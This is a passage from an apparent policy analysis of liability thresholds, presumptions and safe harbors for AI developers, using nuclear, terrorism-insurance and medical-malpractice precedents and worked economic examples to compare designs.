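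"Related" could mean that the harms had the same perpetrator, happened close together or resulted from the same flaw in the model. The last reading is the broadest, because unconnected criminals worldwide can exploit one flaw for months. It also fits negligence law best, since the developer's alleged carelessness is the same each time. But it makes the size of the incident depend on the cause, which the parties may still be disputing. The Future of Life Institute's model act avoids some of this problem by adding up separate incidents within 12 months, though people harmed in January might have to wait until December to learn which rule governed their claims.

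Vague wording in insurance policies can lead to expensive disputes. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had about $3.5 billion of cover for each "occurrence," and after September 11 it argued that the two plane strikes were two occurrences. After years of litigation, juries found one occurrence under some insurers' policies and two under others, partly because the insurers had agreed to different wording.

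### The whole claim or only the excess

Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at $500 million and the 60 hospitals lose $10 million each. If exceeding the threshold changes the rule for the whole claim, every hospital can sue for its full loss and needs to prove only ordinary negligence, subject to the presumption. If it changes the rule only for the excess, the safe harbor still protects the developer from liability for the first $500 million, and the hospitals together can recover at most $100 million, or about $1.7 million each if split equally.

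Ball's wording favors the first reading, because he describes a safe harbor that applies to "incidents" below the threshold. But the excess rule has an advantage in court, because an extra dollar of damage adds only a dollar of liability. Under the whole-claim rule, that dollar can expose the developer to $500 million of liability, so both sides will spend heavily on arguing about it. This jump in liability also affects how much developers spend on precautions.

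An excess rule doesn't work for deaths. If 51 people die and the threshold is 50, nobody can sensibly decide which family has the 51st claim. An excess rule would also require the court to divide money among plaintiffs who sued at different times, or to make the earliest plaintiffs wait until it knew the total. A legislature that wants a death threshold will need a whole-claim rule for at least that part of the statute.

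### Measuring the harm before the lawsuit

In an ordinary lawsuit, the jury calculates damages after deciding that the defendant is liable. A harm threshold reverses the order, because the court needs to know the total damages before it can decide which liability rule applies. Ball concedes that damages are hard to estimate "in the absence of litigation, which this proposal is intended to avoid," and he does not suggest a neutral estimator.

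A judge could instead rely on what the plaintiffs allege. Federal courts do this in disputes between citizens of different states, which must involve more than $75,000. They generally accept a plaintiff's good-faith figure unless the claim is certainly worth less. With a $500 million threshold, plaintiffs would have a reason to allege more than that amount, and a developer with a certificate could rarely end a big case early. A single hospital would also struggle to honestly estimate the total harm, because others would have suffered most of it.

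The judge could hold a short trial on the size of the harm. This would give both sides a fair hearing, but it would require much of the expert evidence that a safe harbor is meant to avoid. Victims suing in other courts could also get different totals for the same attack. A single official finding that binds every court would prevent these conflicts, and Congress has tried this approach for nuclear accidents.

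### Extraordinary nuclear occurrences

The Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear operators' liability, but it also makes some accidents easier to sue over. Under a provision added by *Public Law 89-645* (1966), an operator loses several of its usual defenses if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." *Senate Report 108-218* describes this as a trade in which reactor owners give up most defenses in exchange for limits on their liability.

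In its decision on Three Mile Island, the NRC (1980) explained what victims gain. They no longer have to prove negligence, and the defendants cannot argue that the victims contributed to their own injuries. Victims may also have more time to sue. They still have to prove that they suffered a loss, how large it was, and that the accident caused it.

eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets out two criteria that an accident must meet. The first is met if somebody outside the plant received, or could have received, more than a listed dose of radiation, such as 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid. It is also met if at least 100 square meters of land outside the plant is contaminated above certain levels.

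The second criterion concerns damage, and an accident can meet it in any of three ways:

- Five or more people outside the plant die or go to the hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people suffer $5,000 or more each, and the total is at least $1 million.

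Damage includes the cost of restoring property, or its value if restoration is impractical, as well as the loss of its use and money lost through sensible steps to avoid radiation. Probable future damage counts too. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted these dollar figures in 1968, and they have not changed since. Five million dollars then would be more than $45 million today, close to the bottom of Martin's range.

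The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can decide on its own initiative to consider whether an accident qualifies, or an affected person, the operator or an insurer can petition it to do so. If the NRC does not have enough information within seven days of learning of the event, it publishes a request for evidence, and its staff then prepare a report. If it makes no finding within 90 days of publishing the request, the accident does not qualify, although the NRC can extend the deadline. Courts cannot review the decision.

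### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on March 28, 1979, and the governor advised some people nearby to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for public comments that July. A staff panel held a hearing in Harrisburg, where seven people spoke, and the panel issued its report on December 31. On April 16, 1980, the commissioners decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

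The accident did not meet the first criterion. The staff calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever radiation was highest, and even that dose was generally below the threshold by a factor of four to 25. The highest dose any real person received was probably about 75 millirem, less than 1 percent of the whole-body threshold. Lawyers for local residents proposed instead using an imaginary child who stayed downwind at the edge of the site throughout the 43 days of iodine releases. The NRC replied that it could not base its decision on such an unrealistic case.

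The NRC did, however, treat the listed doses as a guide rather than rigid limits, because radiation measurements are uncertain. It would have found the first criterion met if a reasonable calculation had given a dose in the "tens of rems."

The second criterion was harder to apply. Residents had filed claims for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business. The NRC wrote that apart from evacuation costs, most of which the victims had already recovered, damages "can only be ascertained after extended litigation." It also doubted that Congress had meant to include losses that radiation had not directly caused. Since the accident had not met the first criterion, the NRC made no finding on the second.

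The residents' lawyers also asked the NRC to wait, because cleaning up the reactor might release more radiation. The NRC refused, saying that any later release above the legal limits would be a separate incident and that Congress had wanted quick decisions. In 1981, after the NRC had made its decision, the defendants settled a class action for $25 million, five times the damage threshold, though some of the money was for a public health fund.

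The rules assume that an accident is very unlikely to cause substantial damage without a substantial release of radiation. The NRC acknowledged in 1980 that this was not necessarily true and began reconsidering both criteria. Twenty years later, NRC staff recommended withdrawing the proposed amendments and denying a petition to change the rules. Five people who had lived near the plant filed the petition, according to the NRC's formal reply in October 2000. Public Citizen complained in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that the petitioners had waited two decades for an answer.

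An AI statute could use a similarly quick physical test, such as the number of hospital networks disabled or the hours that emergency rooms were closed, which an agency could measure within days. But these measures might be as poor a guide to financial losses as radiation was at Three Mile Island. No instrument measures fraud the way a dosimeter measures radiation, and victims of data theft may not discover it for months.

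Copying the NRC's procedure would also be harsher on AI victims than it was on Three Mile Island's neighbors, who could still sue for negligence under Pennsylvania law after the NRC's negative finding. Under Ball's two-tier design, a finding that the harm was too small would prevent victims from suing for negligence. It would be hard to justify giving one agency that power without letting victims appeal, even though appeals would delay every case. An independent accident investigator would be a better choice to make the finding than the commission that licenses the certifying bodies, because a finding of disaster would reflect badly on the commission's own supervision.

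### Certifying terrorist attacks

Congress set a threshold that is easier to measure in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from large attacks. The treasury secretary decides whether to certify an attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. Property and casualty insurance losses must exceed $5 million for an attack to be certified. As with the nuclear rules, courts cannot review the decision.

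Insurers keep records of their claims, so the secretary has better figures than the NRC had. But uninsured losses don't count, and neither do payments under health and life insurance. A similar test for AI would undercount harm to anyone without suitable insurance, including most victims of small frauds.

Certification also replaces victims' state claims over deaths, injuries and property damage with a federal claim, although courts still take most of the legal rules from the state where the attack happened. A business that has declined terrorism coverage may be better off without certification, because its policy may exclude certified attacks. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and the law set no deadline for deciding. In 2015 Congress ordered the Treasury to write rules with a timeline for future decisions.

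Under a second threshold, the government pays nothing unless insurers' combined losses exceed $200 million. Above that, it pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses beyond a deductible based on the insurer's premiums. The amount each insurer receives therefore depends on its own losses and deductible, not on how far the industry's losses exceed $200 million. A legislature could similarly use total losses to decide whether an AI disaster qualifies and a separate formula to decide how much each victim can recover.

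### A loss near the line

Suppose criminals use a certified developer's model to attack 50 hospitals, and a month later a different gang uses the same method on six clinics. The threshold is $500 million in property damage from "an incident or series of related incidents." The hospitals want the attacks to count as related because the combined damage is more likely to exceed the threshold, and the developer wants them counted separately for the same reason.

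| Loss | Hospitals' figure | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed equipment | $410 million | $330 million |
| Restoring data | $60 million | $60 million |
| Lost income | $90 million | $0 |
| Second attack | $35 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **$595 million** | **$390 million** |

The hospitals value the equipment at its replacement cost. The developer subtracts for age, since many of the machines were ten years old. The hospitals also want to count lost income. They argue that a scanner nobody can use is damaged property, and that the lost income measures the loss of its use, which the nuclear rules count. The developer answers that the legislature wrote "property damage" and could have mentioned income if it wanted to include it.

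If the assessor accepts the hospitals' figure for equipment but excludes lost income, the harm from the first attack comes to $470 million. Whether the total crosses the threshold then depends on whether the attack on the six clinics counts as part of the same incident. The hospitals say the attacks were related because both gangs exploited the same weakness, which the developer had not fixed. The developer points out that the gangs did not know each other and used different accounts, and it cites the NRC's treatment of later radiation releases as separate incidents. Including the clinics brings the total to $505 million. The victims could then sue for ordinary negligence over the full amount under a whole-claim rule, but only over the $5 million above the threshold under an excess rule.

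An assessor might only be able to estimate the harm as a range that includes the threshold, say $470 million to $530 million. The statute would then need to specify who has the burden of proof. If the safe harbor is an affirmative defense, the developer would normally have to prove that the harm was below the threshold, and it would probably fail. The plaintiffs would probably fail on the same evidence if the statute instead required them to prove that the harm crossed the threshold.

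A death threshold might be even harder to apply. When ambulances have to travel farther, some patients die who would otherwise have lived, but doctors often cannot say which ones. A statistician might estimate that the attack caused 60 extra deaths, with a plausible range of 35 to 85. The hospitals would rely on that estimate to show that the attack caused more than 50 deaths, while the developer would demand that they identify 51 people it killed.

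## How the switch changes a developer's incentives

A developer decides how much to spend on safety long before an assessor can determine whether an attack cost $390 million or $595 million. Liability affects that decision through the average amount the company expects to pay over the years. All of Ball's designs reduce this amount, but some do so mostly for small harms and others for harms of every size, so they discourage different precautions.

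### A model of expected liability

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, starts with a firm that spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident. If an accident does harm h, the victims sue with probability q, and the firm pays either h or everything it owns, y, whichever is smaller. It chooses x to minimize its total expected cost:

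x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Society would be better off if the firm minimized x + p(x) × h, its spending on care plus all the expected harm. When some victims don't sue or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm pays for only part of the harm and so spends too little on care.

In this model, victims who sue always win. A presumption makes it harder for them to win, so q can instead stand for the chance that victims sue and win. A developer's expected liability for an incident is then the chance of the incident, times the damages the developer can pay, times q.

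Suppose a developer faces four possible incidents of user misuse and can pay at most $20 billion. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Harm | Chance per year | Expected harm | Expected harm the developer could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $400 million | 2% | $8 million | $8 million |
| $600 million | 1% | $6 million | $6 million |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | $50 million | $20 million |
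| **Total** | | **$69 million** | **$39 million** |

Plaintiffs win 40 percent of cases without a presumption and 25 percent with one. Under ordinary negligence, the developer expects to pay 40 percent of $39 million, or $15.6 million a year. If a safe harbor covers harms below $500 million and a presumption applies above that, the developer can be held liable only for the two largest incidents, so it expects to pay 25 percent of $26 million, or $6.5 million a year.

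The next table also shows what the developer would save by halving the chance of the $50 billion incident or the $400 million one. Halving the larger risk would reduce expected harm to society by $25 million a year, and halving the smaller one would reduce it by $4 million.

| Rule | Expected liability per year | Saved by halving the $50 billion risk | Saved by halving the $400 million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
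| Ordinary negligence | $15.6 million | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| Full safe harbor | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Safe harbor, then presumption above $500 million | $6.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 |
| Safe harbor, then no protection above $500 million | $10.4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Presumption for all claims | $9.75 million | $2.5 million | $1 million |

No rule gives the developer an incentive worth more than $4 million to take a precaution worth $25 million to everyone else. Most of the gap arises because the developer couldn't pay for all the harm, which reduces the incentive from $25 million to $10 million. The chance that plaintiffs would lose reduces it further. For the largest risk, the incentive is the same whether the presumption covers all claims or only those above the threshold. The two designs differ only for smaller harms, where a safe harbor removes the incentive and a presumption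 weakens it.

The drop in the plaintiffs' chance of winning from 40 to 25 percent assumes a strong presumption, such as one that only clear and convincing evidence can overcome. A bursting-bubble presumption would leave that chance at about 40 percent. The two-tier design would then cost the developer $10.4 million, the same as having no protection above the threshold, and a presumption for all claims would cost it the full $15.6 million.

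### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that care also makes a developer more likely to win in court. Suppose that halving the risk of the largest incident costs $5 million a year. If the developer's chance of losing a case over that incident stays at 40 percent, the precaution cuts expected liability for it from $8 million to $4 million, so the developer declines. But the jury will hear about the precaution, which might lower the chance of losing to 20 percent. Expected liability then falls to $2 million, and the $6 million saving justifies the precaution. Under the presumption, if the chance similarly halves from 25 to 12.5 percent, the saving is $3.75 million and the developer still declines.

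Legal fees and bad publicity are also missing. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. Negligence suits are good at causing this damage because plaintiffs have to find evidence of fault. The hospitals could still find the engineers' email under a presumption, so even a developer confident of winning would have some reason to avoid writing such an email or acting in a way that would prompt one.

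Developers may not bear the cost of liability at all. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to other businesses and charges by the token. In this model, making the provider liable for accidents at those businesses raises its fees but leaves everyone's investment and profits unchanged. If real markets worked this way, switching from a safe harbor to a presumption would mostly change prices. That seems less likely for a rare catastrophe caused by a criminal. Liability for such a catastrophe doesn't grow steadily with each customer's purchases, and a developer may struggle to charge more than rivals with better safety records.

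### How a presumption separates careful developers from careless ones

Reducing developers' average chance of losing in court doesn't necessarily make them less careful. Suppose plaintiffs win 50 percent of cases against careless developers and 30 percent against careful ones. If a presumption cut these figures to 35 and 15 percent, being careful would still lower a developer's chance of losing by 20 percentage points. If it cut them to 25 and 20 percent, being careful would lower that chance by only five points.

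In *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000) model a company that decides how much effort to make and may then be sued. The presumption determines how the court weighs each side's evidence. A strong presumption for defendants prevents lawsuits altogether but encourages shirking, while a strong one for plaintiffs does the reverse. Under a moderate presumption, some companies shirk and some people sue. The best setting depends on how much effort matters to society, what it costs to file a suit, and how much more easily a diligent company can defend itself than a shirking one can.

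The last of these conditions is a good test for an AI bill. If plaintiffs can rebut the presumption by proving that nobody read the alerts, a developer that did read them has a large advantage in court. Ohio's HB 628 gives that developer less of an advantage, because an honest developer that did the bare minimum has the same protection as one that did much more. A standard of clear and convincing evidence falls between these two. It protects a developer that used safeguards experts would disagree about, and much of the work of making a new technology safer involves such safeguards.

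Bernardo and colleagues also explain why a legislature might accept some shirking. Lawsuits are expensive, and if most of them fail, a presumption that discourages filing can save more than the lost precautions were worth. This argument is stronger for small harms than for large ones. A $2 million trial costs two-thirds of the amount at stake in a $3 million fraud, but less than 1% of the amount at stake in a dispute over $600 million of hospital equipment. Litigation costs therefore give some support for protecting developers more heavily below a threshold.

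Presumptions also affect record-keeping. In *Presumption of Negligence*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2024) argue that they change how much people invest in evidence, how careful they are, and how much risky activity they undertake. They suggest that lawmakers should consider who is the "best discovery-bearer." In an AI case, that would usually be the developer, since it has the logs. A developer that had to prove it was careful would want to keep those logs for years. If the law presumes it was careful, old logs would mostly be a risk to it, so the certifying body would have to require it to keep them.

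### The cliff at the threshold

Under a whole-claim rule, a developer with a certificate owes nothing for ordinary negligence that causes $499 million of damage. If the damage is $501 million and plaintiffs win a quarter of cases, its expected liability is about $125 million. With no protection above the threshold, its expected liability is about $200 million.

The jump in liability at the threshold distorts spending on safeguards on both sides of it. A safeguard that would reduce the damage from an attack from $510 million to $490 million prevents $20 million of harm, but saves the developer about $127 million if the attack happens. A safeguard that would reduce it from $490 million to $50 million prevents $440 million of harm and saves the developer nothing in negligence damages. A rational company would buy the first, even though the second prevents far more harm. It would also pay more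 attention to sudden, large attacks than to thousands of unrelated frauds, unless the statute added the losses from the frauds together.

The cliff might do some good during an attack. A developer that knew the damage had reached $480 million would have a strong reason to shut down suspicious accounts at once, even if that annoyed honest customers. It would have less reason to hurry at $80 million. However, a company that watched an attack and did nothing would probably be reckless, and Ball's safe harbor doesn't protect recklessness. The incentive is mainly missing for precautions that a developer would have to take months earlier, such as hiring enough people to read alerts.

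Uncertainty makes the jump in expected liability at the threshold more gradual. A developer planning next year's budget can't predict whether an attack would do $450 million or $550 million of damage, or whether an assessor would count lost income. If the developer thinks a typical $450 million attack has a one-in-five chance of ending up above the threshold, its expected payout for attacks of that size is already more than zero.

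An excess rule counts only the harm above the threshold, so liability no longer jumps when harm crosses it. In the invented example, the $600 million incident would count as only $100 million, while the $50 billion incident would still exhaust the developer's $20 billion. Expected liability with a presumption would fall from $6.5 million to $5.25 million, but the incentive to prevent the largest incident would stay the same. An excess rule therefore looks better than a whole-claim rule for property damage, though it cannot work for deaths.

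Both rules could discourage a company from looking for victims. Ramakrishnan warns that liability of any kind gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the harm they cause. This worries him more in AI than elsewhere because outsiders depend on developers to learn about the risks. The temptation to avoid looking would be greatest just below a threshold, where one more hospital's report could raise a developer's liability from zero to $125 million. Well below the threshold, a safe harbor might make developers more open, because admitting to a small incident would no longer invite a negligence suit. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to discover and disclose an incident. A statute with a threshold would need something similar, or a duty to report harm of any size.

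### Care beyond the certified minimum

Shavell's model helps explain why lawmakers often combine safety rules with liability. A regulator cannot see exactly how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all firms, suited to a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on safety, and riskier firms spend too little. If firms are also liable, the riskier ones go beyond the standard because they know they have more to lose. The regulator can then set a lower standard, which spares the safer firms some unnecessary expense.

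Suppose two developers meet the same certification standard. One sells a tutoring chatbot, and the other sells agents that manage computer networks. Each could hire an extra team of reviewers for $3 million a year, which would prevent $1 million of expected harm at the tutoring company and $10 million at the network company. Both companies could pay for any harm they caused. If plaintiffs win 40 percent of the time, the team cuts the network company's expected liability by $4 million, so the company hires it. The tutoring company doesn't, which is sensible because the team would cost more than the harm it prevented. Under a full safe harbor, neither company hires the team. A presumption that lowered the plaintiffs' chance of winning to 25 percent would shrink the network company's saving to $2.5 million, so it would hire the team for $2 million but not for $3 million.

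This supports Weil and Arnold's complaint that a safe harbor leaves companies with little reason to do what nobody has expressly required. A certifying body could tailor its standards to each developer, and Ball's would have more freedom to do this than most regulators. But these bodies would have to find out how developers differ, whereas under negligence law the network company acts on what it already knows.

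Shavell's model also shows when removing liability does little harm. If victims rarely sue, or a firm's assets are tiny compared with the damage it could do, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, and regulation alone works just as well. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists these two problems along with administrative costs and whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk. AI developers know far more than the authorities, which favors liability. But the first two problems favor regulation, because victims of an AI-assisted fraud may never learn that AI was involved, and no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes.

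Liability works best for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, but the safe harbor removes it for every such harm below Ball's $500 million threshold. Negligence claims return above the threshold, though the developer's limited assets make them less effective far above it. The case for the two-tier design is therefore strongest for harms between $500 million and the most the developer can pay. That range could be wide, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, a record according to EconoFact.

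The strongest economic argument for a full safe harbor is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms whose work benefits society more than it benefits them. Courts sometimes wrongly decide that a safe firm should have taken more precautions, and fear of this keeps some of these firms from operating. A regulator can help by judging in advance which firms are safe and limiting their liability. If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe firm for a safe one, it should exempt the firms it approves from all liability. If it does make such mistakes, full exemption is still best as long as the unsafe firms would be worth having even without precautions. Otherwise, courts should award reduced damages against approved firms, which deters some of the unsafe ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer write that the theory might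 justify full protection for vaccines but not for airplanes.

AI has some of the features that favor protecting developers from liability, since many people benefit from it without paying the developer. But Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that the government cannot subsidize the activity, which Weil proposes to do, and they leave out firms that cannot pay damages. Their conclusion also depends on the regulator's accuracy, and certifying bodies would use tests that often measure the wrong thing. A model that can help cripple 300 hospitals is hard to justify without any precautions, so for harms on that scale their theory points toward reduced liability. A presumption is a crude way to reduce it, because the developer pays less often but still pays the full amount when it loses. A cap on damages for certified developers would fit the theory better and make costs easier to predict.

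### Harms larger than the developer can pay for

A judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it could cause, takes too few precautions and takes on too many dangerous projects. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage, and who will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could never lose more than its $100 million.

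Shavell shows that the shortage of precautions is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, taking care only makes an accident less likely, whereas under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care also escapes liability if an accident happens. Taking care may therefore be worthwhile even for a company that could pay for only part of the harm.

Ramakrishnan applies this to AI using the example of a developer that has $5 billion, could cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programs. He gives each program's cost and remaining risk, and the rest of this table follows from those numbers.

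| Program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Expected payment if liable | Total cost if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic program because its total cost, $60 million, is the lowest. If the developer is liable only for negligence and a jury would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, it chooses that program, which costs $50 million and leaves it with no liability. Ramakrishnan's own figures cast doubt on his view that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program. If the jury would accept only that program, the developer would have to spend $200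 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, so it would stay with the basic one. The comprehensive program would be the cheapest choice only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets.

A presumption of reasonable care could undo the improvement. If the presumption let a developer with the basic program lose only half its cases, that program's total cost would fall to $35 million, and the developer would no longer pay $50 million for the advanced one. A full safe harbor might do better if the certifying body required the advanced program. The developer would then pay $50 million for the program and owe no damages, just as it would under a negligence rule whose requirements it knew in advance. A presumption would need an equally strict certification standard to keep the developer from returning to the basic program. Certification standards therefore matter most for the largest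 harms, where the threat of damages is weakest.

Company lawyers may strengthen the effect of negligence law. Ramakrishnan expects a general counsel to tell executives that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection against bankruptcy. Strict liability would remove that argument. With a full safe harbor, the lawyer could tell executives exactly what to do to get the certificate, but would have little reason to recommend doing more. With a presumption that plaintiffs can rebut by proving carelessness, the lawyer could explain how to get the certificate and still argue that exceeding best practice offers some protection.

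Liability can even make a developer more dangerous after a disaster. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer awaiting a verdict that could bankrupt it might rush ahead with a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Its owners have little left to lose if this fails. A presumption would reduce this temptation by making the ruinous verdict less likely. The developer would also have to worry that further recklessness would turn the jury against it.

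Shavell discusses several imperfect remedies. Legislators could require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude smaller firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not the worst. They could extend liability to a parent company or anyone else who controls the firm and has money. Direct safety rules work even on a firm with no assets, but such a firm can obey them and still have no reason to avoid an activity too dangerous to be worth doing. AI certification has the same weakness if the certifying body checks only how a developer releases a model and never whether it should. Criminal penalties can deter people who have nothing to lose financially. Ramakrishnan suggests a milder version, making executives and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk.

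### Insurance

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has less reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 would have to buy $100,000 of cover, and 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The hypothetical AI developer would similarly spend 60% of its premium for the $50 billion incident on damage beyond the $20 billion it has, so it might reasonably decide not to buy the policy.

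Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as most states do for drivers. This works well if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and charge accordingly. If it cannot, Shavell finds that compulsory cover makes things worse, because the customer no longer risks even its own assets. Checking whether an AI developer's staff take alerts seriously is much harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers, though a certifying body's audit might help.

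*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that liability insurers can influence a company only as far as the company is liable. If insurers proved good at reducing a particular AI risk, that would be a reason to make developers more liable for it. Weil and Arnold add that compulsory insurance would not get around a safe harbor, because premiums would not reflect the risk of harm the insurer did not have to pay for.

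The threshold could be badly placed for insurance. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. They cannot price the risk that a flaw in a widely used model leads to thousands of claims at once. With a $500 million threshold, Ball's safe harbor would remove liability for roughly the losses that insurers say they can absorb and keep it for the ones they cannot price.

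Insurers also learn about larger claims from smaller ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that a risk is insurable only if, among other conditions, someone can assess how likely and how severe the losses are. If victims cannot sue over ordinary negligence below $500 million, insurers will see few of the $5 million and $50 million claims that would help them estimate the chance of a $5 billion one. A presumption for all claims would leave at least some of those cases in the courts, but insurers would also have to guess how often judges and juries would find it rebutted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favors strict liability for certain catastrophes partly so that insurers can concentrate on the technology instead of predicting how courts will rule.

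Insurers have been cutting back their cover for AI risks. The law firm Fenwick describes new exclusions and narrower definitions ahead of the 2026 renewals, which may leave a company with several policies, none of which covers it fully. AI Central reports that new standard wording lets insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary commercial liability policies. If developers cannot buy cover for harms above the threshold, the judgment-proof problem remains.

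Some proposals would spread the largest losses more widely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that frontier developers could insure one another against catastrophes through a nonprofit insurer. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. If one developer still could not pay, the rest of the industry would cover the remainder, which would give every company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. The first step would be a national database of AI incidents, because insurers lack the loss data they need to set prices. The database would be even more valuable if a safe harbor kept small claims out of court.

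### Whether developers would still opt in

Certification would be voluntary, so a developer would compare what the certificate costs with what it saves. In the invented example, a full safe harbor saves $15.6 million a year compared with ordinary negligence. The two-tier design saves $9.1 million with a presumption above the threshold and $5.2 million with no protection there. A presumption for all claims saves $5.85 million. If audits and extra precautions cost $7 million a year, the developer would seek certification under a full safe harbor or the two-tier design with a presumption, but not under the other two.

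Ball concedes that a presumption for all claims might lead "some number of industry actors" to stay out of the scheme. With a bursting-bubble presumption, that number could be large. The certificate would save developers almost nothing in damages, so they would need other reasons to join, such as reassuring customers or getting cheaper insurance. In the two-tier design, developers would still get the safe harbor for small harms, so Ball's threshold does more to keep them in the scheme than a weak presumption could.

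The developers that joined the scheme might not be the safest. A company twice as likely to cause each incident would save $31.2 million under a full safe harbor, so it would gain most from a lenient certificate. A careful company would gain less because it already expects to win most of its cases. Strict standards would correct this by making the certificate expensive for companies with a lot to fix, but some of those companies would then stay out. Companies won't join a voluntary scheme if the required precautions cost more than the protection is worth, so weakening the protection also limits how strict the certifying bodies can be.

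Ball presents the choice as an advantage. Some people believe tort liability is more effective and less burdensome than other kinds of oversight, and he would put that belief to "a kind of market test" by letting companies choose. But the test would show only which system companies prefer. The hospitals and their patients would have no say, and a company might prefer certification because it shifted losses onto them.

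The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that the scheme also depends on keeping liability harsh. Developers will accept private oversight only if they fear ordinary liability, so legislators who wanted certification to succeed would have a reason not to fix the faults Ball finds in tort law. The model partly supports this. If courts dismissed more misuse cases and the plaintiffs' chance of winning fell from 40 to 20 percent, a full safe harbor would be worth only $7.8 million. Sensible reforms to negligence law could therefore leave developers with little reason to seek certification.

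National security concerns could also reduce participation. Leicht expects some developers to claim that they cannot share sensitive information with private auditors, and expects governments to exempt them. If governments instead required certifying bodies to meet expensive security standards, few organizations could afford to become one, so there would be little of the competition that Ball wants.

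Leicht's most serious objection is that a developer may stop caring about lawsuits. If it believes its next system will transform the world, it may expect today's courts to matter little afterward, and it could opt out of certification. Suppose it thinks that being first would be worth $1 trillion and that skipping three months of testing would improve its chances by one percentage point. Skipping the tests is then worth $10 billion, several hundred times its expected liability under ordinary negligence, so replacing a safe harbor with a presumption would make no noticeable difference.

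Leicht accepts that such situations may be rare, but thinks many of the worst outcomes would start in them. He would let private bodies handle ordinary AI products while the government kept a narrow power to intervene before a dangerous release. He worries that officials who no longer did the everyday work would lose the expertise to use that power. Ramakrishnan, who also thinks lawsuits cannot be the main protection against the largest risks, wants a law that requires developers to investigate those risks and gives government officials or independent experts the authority to check that work before anyone is hurt.

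## Evidence from medicine, drugs and data security

No AI developer has yet relied on a presumption of reasonable care in court, so nobody can measure how such a presumption affects safety. The nearest evidence comes from doctors, drug makers and companies that hold personal data, because lawmakers have changed how easily people can sue them. Texas and Indiana have presumptions for manufacturers, but the most useful studies concern immunity, defenses, caps on damages and new standards of care.

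### Doctors who follow guidelines

Some malpractice reformers want to protect doctors who follow approved clinical guidelines. As with AI certification, an outside body would decide what good practice is. The protection would work like an affirmative defense, because the doctor would have to prove that the treatment followed the guideline. The Oregon Medical Liability Task Force (2010) urged the state's policymakers to support research on such a safe harbor.

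Kachalia, Little, Isavoran and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and asked how each would have ended under a hypothetical safe harbor. The rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of claims, or about three.

AHRQ's *Carilion Medical Center*, a page of project summaries from the federal health research agency that funded the work, describes 907 malpractice claims. Reviewers found an applicable guideline in only 133 of them. Even in those cases, a safe harbor helps only a doctor who followed the guideline and would otherwise have had to pay, and doctors who follow guidelines usually have a good defense already. The researchers estimated the savings at $4 million in 2008, when malpractice payments in Oregon totaled about $46.4 million, according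 to the task force. Under some versions of the rule, patients might also have collected on claims that had paid them nothing, presumably because departing from an official guideline would count against the doctor.

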